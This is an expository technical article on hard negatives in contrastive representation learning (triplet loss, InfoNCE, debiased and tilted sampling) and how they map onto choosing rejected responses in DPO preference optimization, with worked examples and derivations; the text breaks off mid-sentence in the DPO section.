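# Hard negatives in contrastive representation learning and what they teach about choosing rejected responses in preference optimization

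## How contrastive learning and DPO learn from negative examples

Contrastive learning trains a neural network to place matching items, such as two photographs of one person, close together and non-matching items far apart. Face recognition and document search rely on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has preferred one answer to the other. Both methods learn from negative examples as well as positive ones, so someone has to choose which negative examples to use. Engineers have worked on that choice for about a decade in contrastive learning, but DPO dates only from 2023.

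### Embeddings, anchors and negatives

An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that a model assigns to an image or text so that inputs with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained a network that turns a photograph of a face into 128 numbers. All the vectors have length one, so the squared distance between two of them ranges from 0 (identical) to 4 (opposite). Two photographs of the same person should have vectors that are close together, whatever the lighting or pose.

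Training uses three photographs at a time. The anchor is one photograph of a person, the positive is another photograph of the same person, and the negative shows somebody else.

The same scheme works for text. Dense retrieval is search that ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's embedding. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example query "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage that answers it, about the actor Sala Baker, who played the villain Sauron. A keyword search has trouble matching them because "bad guy" and "villain" have no word in common. We can add two more passages to this example, one saying that Elijah Wood played the hobbit Frodo in the Lord of the Rings films and one explaining how to prune apple trees. The query is the anchor, the Baker passage is the positive,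 and the other two are negatives. Like the positive, the Frodo passage is about an actor and his role in the films, whereas the apple passage is unrelated.

### The triplet loss and InfoNCE

A loss is a number that training pushes down. FaceNet's is the triplet loss:

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\left(0,\ \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 - \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2 + \alpha\right)$$

Here $a$, $p$ and $n$ are the anchor, positive and negative, $f$ is the network that produces the embeddings, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is squared distance. The margin $\alpha$ is how much farther from the anchor the negative must be than the positive, in squared distance, for the loss to be zero. Schroff and colleagues set it to 0.2. Suppose the positive lies at squared distance 0.5 from the anchor. A negative at 1.5 gives a loss of zero, so the network learns nothing from it. A negative at 0.6 is farther away than the positive but inside the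 margin, so the loss is 0.1. A negative at 0.3 is closer than the positive, and the loss is 0.4.

Most later work uses InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. It poses a multiple-choice question: given one positive and a set of negatives, which is the positive? With a temperature, as in *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* (2020), the loss is

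$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(x,x^+)/\tau)}{\exp(s(x,x^+)/\tau)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(s(x,x_k^-)/\tau)}$$

where $x$ is the anchor, $x^+$ the positive, $x_1^-,\dots,x_K^-$ the $K$ negatives, and $s$ the similarity of two embeddings, usually their dot product. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right choice. Karpukhin and colleagues use the same formula with plain dot products and no temperature.

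The temperature $\tau$, a positive number, sets how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose the Baker passage has similarity 0.8 to the query, the Frodo passage 0.7 and the apple passage 0.1. At $\tau = 1$ the three get probabilities of about 42%, 38% and 21%, so the apple passage still matters. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 changes these to 73%, 27% and less than 0.1%, so almost all the probability on the wrong passages goes to the near miss, the Frodo passage.

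### Where negatives come from

Datasets usually label the matches but not the non-matches. Karpukhin and colleagues had about 21 million Wikipedia passages and, for each question, treated every unlabeled passage as irrelevant by default. Comparing each question with all these passages would take far too much computation, so training needs a sample.

Drawing negatives at random is the simplest method, but a random passage out of 21 million will nearly always be an easy negative, like the one about apple trees. *Negative Sampling for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, points out that easy negatives contribute little to the gradient, the signal training uses to adjust the model.

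Negatives can also come from the training batch, where the positives of the other questions can serve as negatives for a given question. This takes almost no extra computation, because the network has to compute their embeddings anyway. A batch of 128 questions gives each question 127 negatives. To use more negatives than a batch holds, one can store embeddings from earlier batches. A memory bank stores one for every item in the dataset. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) instead uses a queue that adds the newest batch and drops the oldest, so the number of negatives no longer depends on the batch size.

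Mining means searching the corpus for close non-matches. Karpukhin and colleagues searched with BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, and took a high-ranking passage that did not contain the answer. Their best model used the in-batch negatives plus one such passage per question. Researchers can also search with the model being trained. ANCE, a baseline in *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives* (2021), re-encodes the entire corpus every 10,000 training steps and picks new negatives with the updated model.

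Mining looks for hard negatives, which are negatives that the current model scores as close to the anchor. Whether a negative is hard can therefore change during training. A model that has learned little beyond matching words might give the Frodo passage a similarity of 0.85, above the Baker passage at 0.8. After more training, the Frodo passage may score 0.7, which makes it semi-hard, meaning close to the anchor but still scored below the positive. Later it may drop to 0.2 and no longer be hard.

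A false negative is a passage that answers the query but is treated as a negative in training. For example, the corpus might also hold a passage on Tolkien's novel that names Sauron as its chief villain. If nobody labelled that passage as an answer, the loss pushes it away from the query. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, explain how this happens in MS MARCO, a popular training set of search queries. Human assessors saw only a few passages per query and marked the relevant ones, and engineers then treated the rest of the corpus as irrelevant. Mining hard negatives makes false negatives more likely, because a search for the passages closest to a query also finds its unlabelled answers. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, describe the same problem for both images and text. The most useful negatives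 are those that the model wrongly places near the anchor, but the points nearest the anchor are also the most likely to be matches.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive words or word pieces. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ ($w$ for "win") and a rejected response $y_l$ ($l$ for "lose").

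To learn from such pairs one needs a model of how comparisons come out. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Put differently, each response's chance of winning is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 wins 73% of comparisons and a lead of 3 wins 95%. Only the difference counts.

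The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. It fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. For any reward function, the best language model under that penalty has a known formula, and one can turn the formula round to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

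$$r(x,y) = \beta\Big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing else. The part that remains is the implicit reward, and DPO trains on the difference between two of them:

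$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\Big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big), \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The subscript $\theta$ marks the model under training, and the full loss is the average over all pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training has made the chosen response about 148 times as probable as it was under the reference model (a log ratio of 5), its implicit reward is 0.5. If training has made the rejected response about 1/148 as probable, its implicit reward is −0.5. The chosen response then leads by 1, and the loss for this pair is 0.31.

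The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model, not the model's estimate of the response's quality. When training starts from the reference model, as it usually does, every implicit reward is zero at the first step and every pair has the same loss, 0.69, whether the rejected response is gibberish or nearly perfect. In contrast, a pretrained embedding model's similarity scores already distinguish the Frodo passage from the apple passage before contrastive training begins.

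### One prompt and three wrong answers

In an example from *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2025), John buys four notebooks at $3 each, gets 10% off the total and pays with a $20 bill. The task is to find his change. The chosen response calculates a total of $12, subtracts the $1.20 discount to get $10.80, and gives the change as $9.20.

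An easy rejected response would be a paragraph about the usefulness of notebooks at school. A harder one overlooks the discount, subtracts $12 from $20 and answers $8. The hardest applies the discount correctly to get $10.80, but then subtracts $12 in its last line and also answers $8. A checker that looked only at final answers could not tell the second from the third, even though the third agrees with the correct solution until its last step. Lu and colleagues use responses of the third kind and filter out solutions that are wholly off track.

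### Four meanings of "hard"

In contrastive learning, the core meaning of "hard" is closeness to the anchor under the current model. DPO researchers use "hard" or "difficult" to mean at least four different things.

The first is a *small quality gap*. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the difficulty of a pair by the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's; the smaller the difference, the harder the pair. The ratings come with the dataset, so the measure requires no new ones, and it does not depend on the model being trained. In UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs used in many DPO experiments, and in a smaller set from the company Argilla, about half the pairs differ by less than one point.

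Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure a pair's difficulty by its loss under a trained DPO model. They split a dataset in half, train a model with DPO on one half and compute its loss on each pair in the other, then swap the halves and average over three such splits. They use this loss as a proxy for the training step after which a model's implicit rewards keep the chosen response ahead by a fixed amount, which takes more computation to measure. The two measures rank pairs similarly, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 in four models. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rank pairs by how small the chosen response's lead is under an already trained model. The DPO loss falls steadily as that lead grows, so under the same model this is equivalent to ranking pairs by high loss. However,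 Gao and colleagues advise discarding the hardest pairs, while Qi and colleagues advise training on them.

A rejected response with a *high implicit reward* is the closest counterpart to a hard negative in embedding training. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly samples one rejected response per prompt from several candidates. The probability of choosing a candidate rises with its implicit reward under the current model, so it changes as the model trains. A high implicit reward for the rejected response is different from a high loss, which depends on both responses in the pair. The loss can also be high when the rejected response has a low reward, if the chosen response's reward is even lower.

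The last meaning is *similarity of the two texts or their hidden states*, the internal vectors a language model computes as it reads. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) add up the hidden states along each response, take the dot product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses alike. Their simplest case has one-word answers, with "No" chosen and "Never" rejected.

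These measures can classify the same pair differently. The notebook solution that fails in its last line is very similar to the chosen one, but a grader who cares about the answer will rate them far apart, so the pair is hard by similarity and easy by quality gap. Two essays with different arguments and equal merit are easy by similarity and hard by quality gap. Readers therefore need to know which measure an author used before they can interpret a claim that "hard pairs help" or "hard pairs hurt."

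### What corresponds to what

| Contrastive learning | DPO |
|---|---|
| Anchor | Prompt |
| Positive | Chosen response |
| Negatives, often many per anchor | Rejected response, usually one per prompt |
| Similarity of embeddings | Implicit reward |
| Temperature $\tau$, which divides the similarity | $\beta$, which multiplies the log ratio |
| False negative | Pair with the wrong response marked as chosen |

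The match is close enough that Chen and colleagues derive the DPO loss as a special case of an InfoNCE-type loss, with a single negative. But the rows leave out some differences. A photograph of another person is not a match, whereas a rejected response may be a good answer that lost to a slightly better one. Practical advice on DPO data also conflicts. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites two groups who found that larger quality gaps improve the result and two who found moderate gaps better. The question is how far the longer experience with hard negatives can settle such disputes. Each finding from embedding training may apply to DPO pairs unchanged, apply in altered form, or depend on the structure of embeddings and not carry over.

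## Mathematical analysis of hard negatives in contrastive losses

The gradient of the InfoNCE loss gives harder negatives exponentially more weight, even without hard-negative mining, and the temperature sets the strength of this effect. Several later methods presented as ways to add hardness adjust the same exponential weight.

### How much each negative counts

Write $s_+$ for the similarity between anchor and positive, and $s_k$ for the similarity between anchor and negative $k$. The loss is then

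$$L = -\frac{s_+}{\tau} + \log\Big(e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}\Big)$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \frac{P_k}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_+} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k P_k, \qquad P_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

$P_k$ is the softmax probability that the model gives to negative $k$. Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its probability, and the pull on the positive equals the sum of these pushes.

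Take a positive at similarity 0.8 and three negatives at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0.

| Similarity of the negative | $P_k$ at $\tau=0.1$ | Part of the total push | $P_k$ at $\tau=0.5$ | Part of the total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 98% | 0.34 | 59% |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 2% | 0.15 | 26% |
| 0.0 | 0.0002 | 0.1% | 0.08 | 15% |

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ therefore has much the same effect as choosing harder negatives. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, worked out what happens at both extremes of temperature. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the loss becomes a triplet loss with a margin of zero, in which only the nearest negative counts, and only while it scores above the positive. As $\tau$ approaches infinity, all negatives count equally.

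Wang and Liu also trained image models at both temperature extremes and measured the accuracy of a simple classifier on each model's frozen embeddings. The model trained with the zero-temperature loss learned nothing useful. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the equal-weight loss reached 74.8%, against 83.3% for InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.3. The equal-weight loss ignores hardness, but it did well when they selected hard negatives for it. With only the 4,095 nearest negatives for each anchor, it reached 84.8% on CIFAR-10 and came within a point of InfoNCE on three other datasets.

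Very low temperatures did worse than moderate ones. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 51.8% at a temperature of 0.07, 56.4% at 0.3 and 48.3% at 1.0. Wang and Liu attribute the drop at low temperatures to the loss pushing away almost only an image's nearest neighbours, which often show the same kind of thing.

The number of negatives matters too, because many easy ones can outweigh a hard one. One negative with similarity 0.7 among 1,023 with similarity 0.0 receives 52% of the push at $\tau = 0.1$ but only 0.4% at $\tau = 0.5$. *Concrete Jungle* (2026) measured this dilution during training. The gradient on the hard negative fell from about a third of the pull on the positive at batch size 256 to under a fifth at 1,024. Smaller batches restored the signal but lowered accuracy by 1 to 2%.

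Multiplying a hard negative's term by a constant has little effect. Doubling the term changes its share as much as raising the negative's similarity by $\tau \log 2$, which is about 0.07 at a temperature of 0.1. For that reason, *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) lowers the temperature for selected negatives instead.

When each anchor has a single negative, as in most DPO pairs, that negative receives all of the repulsive gradient. Its similarity to the anchor affects only how much that anchor counts compared with other anchors.

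### Sampling bias and the positive-unlabelled correction

The gradient formula applies equally to false negatives. Sampling bias is the distortion caused by drawing negatives from a different distribution than the objective assumes, here because the pool includes matches. In *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) measured its effect on CIFAR-10 by using labels to exclude same-class negatives, which raised accuracy. They then looked for a correction that needs no labels.

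Let $\rho$ be the probability that a random item from the pool matches the anchor. With ten equally common classes, $\rho$ is 0.1. The pool's distribution $p$ is a mixture of matches, $p^+$, and non-matches, $p^-$:

$$p(y) = \rho\, p^+(y) + (1-\rho)\, p^-(y)$$

The ideal loss would draw negatives from $p^-$, but that requires labels. Without them, we can still sample from $p$, and altered copies of the anchor image give rough samples from $p^+$. Solving the equation for $p^-$ is a technique from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains classifiers on examples of one class plus an unlabelled mixture.

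Putting the solution straight into a loss with $N$ negatives gives a long sum with alternating signs, which needs at least $N$ positives. Chuang and colleagues avoid this by letting $N$ grow without limit. The sum over negatives then becomes an average, and the average splits into two parts that one can estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^-}\big[e^{s/\tau}\big] = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{s/\tau}\big] - \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[e^{s/\tau}\big]\Big)$$

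The debiased loss replaces the sum over negatives with $N$ times this estimate. The estimate uses $N$ items from the pool and $M$ extra positives, and its error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{M}$. Sampling error can make the estimate negative, so Chuang and colleagues impose a floor of $e^{-1/\tau}$, the value for a similarity of −1.

Suppose 10% of the pool are false negatives at similarity 0.7 and the rest are true negatives at 0.2, with $\tau = 0.5$. The average exponential is 1.75 over the whole pool and 1.49 over the true negatives alone. If the extra positive also has similarity 0.7, the subtraction gives exactly 1.49. But an altered copy of the anchor will often be closer to it than another photograph of the same class. A copy at 0.8 gives 1.39, a mild overcorrection. At $\tau = 0.1$, the same copy makes the estimate negative, so the floor replaces it and this anchor's negatives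 stop contributing to the gradient. Chuang and colleagues used $\tau = 0.5$ in their experiments on small images.

The loss still pushes away every match in the pool, because the correction does not identify any false negative. The subtracted term pulls the extra positives closer, which cancels this push only on average. The correction still raised accuracy by 4.26 percentage points on STL10, another small-image dataset. On ImageNet-100, where a hundred classes make $\rho$ about 0.01, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.6%.

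The decomposition also assumes that the unlabelled pool is a sample from the whole dataset. *Contrastive Learning with Negative Sampling Correction* (2024) considers it more realistic to treat the pool as a biased portion of the data. If that portion holds fewer matches than $\rho$ implies, the subtraction removes too much.

### Tilting the sample toward hard negatives

The debiased loss has no preference for hard negatives beyond the one in InfoNCE. Robinson and colleagues added one, starting from the distribution

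$$q_\beta(y) \propto e^{\beta s(x,y)}\, p(y)$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary pool. Raising $\beta$ favours items close to the anchor. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in DPO.) The distribution they actually want, $q_\beta^-$, contains only the non-matches in $q_\beta$. They approximate it with the same subtraction as before:

$$q_\beta^-(y) = \frac{q_\beta(y) - \rho\, q_\beta^+(y)}{1-\rho}$$

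where $q_\beta^+$ is the tilted distribution of matches.

Drawing from $q_\beta$ directly would mean changing how training assembles its batches. Robinson and colleagues instead keep the ordinary batch and give each negative an importance weight, which corrects for having sampled from $p$ rather than $q_\beta$:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{\beta s_k}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}}$$

For the three negatives at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0, $\beta = 5$ gives weights of 2.57, 0.35 and 0.08. These sum to three, so the tilt redistributes weight among the negatives without changing the total. The method needs only two more lines of code. In the paper's pseudocode, one of these lines multiplies the exponentials by $\beta$ instead of raising them to the power $\beta$. The two operations agree only at $\beta = 1$, so the line is worth checking before copying the code.

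If training treats the weights as constants, the push on a negative is proportional to $e^{(\beta + 1/\tau)s_k}$. A temperature of 0.5 with $\beta = 8$ therefore divides the push among the negatives in the same proportions as a temperature of 0.1 with $\beta = 0$. The two settings are not equivalent, however, because lowering the temperature also sharpens the comparison with the positive.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain why the same exponential keeps appearing. They use a form of InfoNCE without the positive in the denominator. Its term for the negatives, multiplied by $\tau$, satisfies

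$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{s/\tau}\big] = \max_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{q}[s] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Training thus minimises the average similarity under the worst choice of negatives, with $\tau$ as the price of moving away from the pool. The worst choice is proportional to $e^{s/\tau}p$, which is Robinson's tilt with $\beta = 1/\tau$. A low temperature makes departures cheap.

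Tuning the temperature should therefore capture much of the benefit of tilting. Wu and colleagues tested this on STL10 with SimCLR, a standard method that treats two altered copies of an image as a match and uses ordinary InfoNCE. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 raised SimCLR's accuracy from 81.1% to 87.9%. The same change took Robinson's loss from 87.4% to 87.5% and the debiased loss from 84.3% to 88.2%. So gains over a baseline with an untuned temperature are weak evidence for a new way of choosing negatives.

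### How fast tilting concentrates false negatives

The pool from the earlier example, with 10% false negatives at 0.7 and the rest at 0.2, shows what the tilt costs. The share of false negatives in the tilted sample is

$$\rho_\beta = \frac{0.1\,e^{0.7\beta}}{0.1\,e^{0.7\beta} + 0.9\,e^{0.2\beta}}$$

This is 10% at $\beta = 0$, about 58% at $\beta = 5$ and 94% at $\beta = 10$. The loss then applies its own exponential weight on top. At $\tau = 0.5$, false negatives receive 23%, 79% and 98% of the push at those three settings. At $\tau = 0.1$ they receive 94% with no tilt at all. (Robinson and colleagues apply $\beta$ to similarities that already include the temperature, so a given $\beta$ is steeper in their experiments than here.)

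Their subtraction does not account for this growth, because it uses $\rho$, the share of matches in the original pool, instead of $\rho_\beta$, as Bayes' rule requires. In the example with $\beta = 5$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the correction lowers the average exponential only from 2.97 to 2.85, even if the model has perfect samples of matches, while the value for true negatives is 1.49. At $\beta = 0$ the two shares are equal and the problem disappears.

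Robinson and colleagues found that large values of $\beta$ can hurt, and they give a different reason, which is that altered copies of the anchor only roughly represent all the items that match it. As evidence, they report that when they used labels to supply true positives, accuracy rose with $\beta$ and then levelled off. This suggests that better positives can make up for considerable error in the correction. Without labels, they either tune $\beta$ or gradually lower it to zero during training.

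The calculation also holds similarities fixed, whereas training changes them. Wu and colleagues varied the number of false negatives in CIFAR-10 and found that the best temperature fell as the number rose, although from the shares alone one would expect it to rise. They argue that a pool with more false negatives is further from the ideal distribution, so the loss has to guard against a wider range of distributions, which requires a lower temperature. They still think that InfoNCE gives the nearest negatives too much weight, and propose a version that gives more weight to those at a chosen intermediate similarity.

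### The worst case and the packing of classes

As $\beta$ goes to infinity, $q_\beta^-$ puts all its weight on the non-matches closest to the anchor. Robinson and colleagues prove that the loss then approaches its value under the worst possible distribution of true negatives. Training becomes a game in which an opponent picks the most confusing non-match and the model is trained to keep it far from the anchor.

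Their Theorem 4 describes the best embedding for this game when there are finitely many classes and infinitely many negatives. All items in a class share one point $v_c$ on a sphere, and the points solve

$$\max_{\{v_c\}} \sum_c \rho(c)\, \min_{c' \neq c} \|v_c - v_{c'}\|^2$$

where $\rho(c)$ is the frequency of class $c$. Each class should be as far as possible from its nearest neighbour. With equally common classes this is a ball-packing problem that the botanist Tammes posed in 1930 in a study of pollen grains. Two classes go to opposite ends of the sphere, three form an equilateral triangle, and four in three dimensions form a tetrahedron.

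A companion theorem bounds the error rate of a simple nearest-point classifier when the embedding's loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. For ten equally common classes and embeddings of length one, the bound drops below 100% only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.003.

The packing result depends on the opponent never choosing a false negative. If it could choose any item, the closest one to the anchor would be the anchor itself or an exact match, with a similarity of 1 wherever the other classes lie. The limiting loss would then be $1 - s_+$ on average. An embedding that sends every input to one point would minimise this loss, so there would be no incentive to separate the classes.

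In *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a broad family of losses and ways of favouring hard negatives, the hard-negative loss of any given embedding is at least as large as its ordinary loss. But when labels keep same-class items out of the negatives and the embedding has enough dimensions, both losses have the same minimum, at which the classes are equally spaced. Any advantage of hard negatives must then come from how well training reaches that optimum. Without labels, the optimum changes with the hardness of the negatives.

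### Hard negatives and the bias of the gradient

A separate argument for hard negatives treats the sampled loss as a cheap substitute for a full one, a softmax over every possible answer trained with cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the correct answer. Zhang and Stratos (2021), in *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, asked how far the gradient from the sample departs from the gradient of the full loss. (Noise contrastive estimation is the older name for learning by telling real examples from sampled ones.)

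Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the model's probability for answer $y$ over the full set. Let $\gamma_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that $y$ first enters the small set of candidates and the model then picks it from that set. The bias in the gradient for parameter $\theta_i$ is

$$b_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \big(p_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\frac{\partial s_\theta(x,y)}{\partial \theta_i}\Big]$$

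Suppose the model gives 50% to the correct answer and 40% to one tempting wrong answer, and splits the remaining 10% equally among 998 other wrong answers. The full gradient pushes down the tempting answer's score with weight 0.40. If we draw one negative uniformly at random from the 999 wrong answers, the tempting one rarely appears and its expected weight is about 0.0004, so training barely corrects the model's main mistake. If we instead draw the negative according to the model's probabilities, the tempting answer appears 80% of the time and its expected weight is 0.36.

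Zhang and Stratos compared random and hard negatives in a synthetic test with 1,000 answers and four negatives per step. With random negatives, the sampled loss soon fell to almost zero because the correct answer was easy to tell from random ones, but the gradient stayed biased. With hard negatives, the sampled loss stayed close to the full loss, and the bias vanished as the model improved. They also show that the common mining method, taking the highest-scoring wrong answers, maximises the sampled loss.

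This argument assumes the labels are correct. If assessors never marked a passage that answers the query, the full softmax would push that passage down too, and hard negatives reproduce that mistake more closely. Increasing Robinson's $\beta$ puts more weight on near neighbours, which is risky when labels are missing, but the bias formula shows that avoiding them increases bias when labels are good. How hard the negatives should be therefore depends on the rate of false negatives among the closest items, which may be far higher than in the pool as a whole.

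### The score that InfoNCE learns

Changing the source of negatives changes the correct answer to the training problem as well as the speed of learning. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* derived the optimum of InfoNCE. Suppose a set contains one item from the positive distribution $p^+(y \mid x)$ and the rest from a negative distribution $q(y \mid x)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that item $i$ is the positive is

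$$\frac{p^+(y_i \mid x)/q(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p^+(y_j \mid x)/q(y_j \mid x)}$$

InfoNCE reaches its minimum when its softmax equals this probability, which requires

$$\frac{s^*(x,y)}{\tau} = \log p^+(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x) + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ depends only on the anchor. The loss cannot determine $c(x)$, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the softmax unchanged. The number of negatives does not appear in the formula. The derivation assumes that the score can take any form and that the negatives are drawn independently from one distribution. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) also relies on the second assumption when it interprets the loss.

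The score thus measures how much more often an item appears as a positive than as a negative. If two passages are equally likely to be the labelled answer to a query, but a miner supplies one of them as a negative ten times as often, that passage's optimal score is lower than the other's by $\tau \log 10$, or 0.23 at a temperature of 0.1. In-batch negatives similarly lower the scores of popular passages, because a passage that answers many questions often serves as a negative for other questions. If a miner supplies only close passages, $q$ is zero for all the rest, and the loss does not directly constrain their scores.

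Mining with the current model makes $q$ depend on the scores themselves. Zhang and Stratos state that when negatives are drawn from the model's own probabilities, the sampled gradient is unbiased once the model matches the true distribution. The density ratio contradicts this, since positives and negatives would then have the same distribution and the optimal scores would be equal. For example, suppose the correct label is A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. With one negative, the loss gradient on A's score is 0.072 when the model matches these probabilities, so training moves the model away from them. It settles at 75/25, where the two scores differ by half the true log ratio. The discrepancy shrinks when one label has nearly all the probability, as in Zhang and Stratos's synthetic test, so the low bias they measured there can still be right.

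In this example, mining changes the model's confidence but leaves A ahead of B. That is enough for a search engine, which only has to rank the passages for each query. Zhang and Stratos tried restoring the theoretical target by adjusting each negative's score for its chance of selection. Their task was to match a phrase in a text to a description of the person, place or event it refers to. The correct description was among the top 64 results 81.8% of the time with random negatives, 84.9% with hard negatives, and 83.1% with hard negatives and the correction. In DPO, however, the score depends on the probabilities the model assigns to responses, so changing the distribution of rejected responses can alter what the model writes as well as how it ranks given answers.

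## Mathematical analysis of DPO as a contrastive loss

The DPO loss has the same form as InfoNCE with a single negative, and two papers derive it from ideas in contrastive learning. The two losses are less similar in how much weight they give each pair during training. Whether the choice of rejected responses changes the optimum depends on how the pairs were labeled.

### Preference learning as likelihood estimation

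Chen and colleagues begin without any pairs. Suppose the chosen responses are samples from the ideal model $\pi^*$, the one that earns the most reward under the penalty for drifting from the reference model. To fit these samples, they define a probability model

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}}{Z_\theta(x)}, \qquad Z_\theta(x) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}$$

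Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, and $\mu$ is a proposal distribution, meaning any source of responses that one can sample from, such as the reference model or a mixture of other models. The normalizing constant $Z_\theta(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Maximum likelihood makes the chosen responses as probable as possible under $p_\theta$. Apart from a term that does not depend on $\theta$, the loss for one chosen response is

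$$-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) + \log Z_\theta(x)$$

The first term is easy to compute, but the second involves every possible response. Its gradient is the average gradient of $\hat r_\theta$ over responses drawn from $p_\theta$, so training has to lower $\hat r_\theta$ on responses that are likely under $p_\theta$. We can't compute that average exactly, so we have to estimate it from samples.

A known technique, ranking noise contrastive estimation, mixes the chosen response with $M$ samples from $\mu$ and asks which candidate is the real one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $i$ is real is proportional to $p_\theta(y_i \mid x)/\mu(y_i \mid x)$. The proposal distribution cancels in this ratio, which leaves only the exponentiated implicit reward:

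$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}}{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)} + \sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_k)}}$$

This is InfoNCE with the implicit reward in place of the similarity divided by $\tau$. With $M = 1$, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator gives $-\log \sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l))$, which is the DPO loss. In this derivation, a rejected response is a sample used to estimate the normalizing constant, and it doesn't have to be a bad answer.

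The derivation explains the form of the loss, but it gives the intended optimum only at $\beta = 1$. Maximum likelihood fits $p_\theta$, which generally differs from the language model $\pi_\theta$. If $\mu$ is the reference model, $p_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta}\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}$, so it matches $\pi_\theta$ only at $\beta = 1$. Since $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, a perfect fit makes the implicit reward equal to $r/\beta$ plus a constant, whereas the original DPO argument makes it equal to $r$ plus a constant. At $\beta = 0.1$, the differences in implicit reward would be ten times too large.

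### The sampling rule

If rejected responses serve to estimate a gradient, some samples should do this better than others. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, estimates such gradients with a short random walk that starts at a training example and moves toward items that the model makes probable. Chen and colleagues use a single step of such a walk. They draw several candidates from $\mu$ and select candidate $i$ with probability

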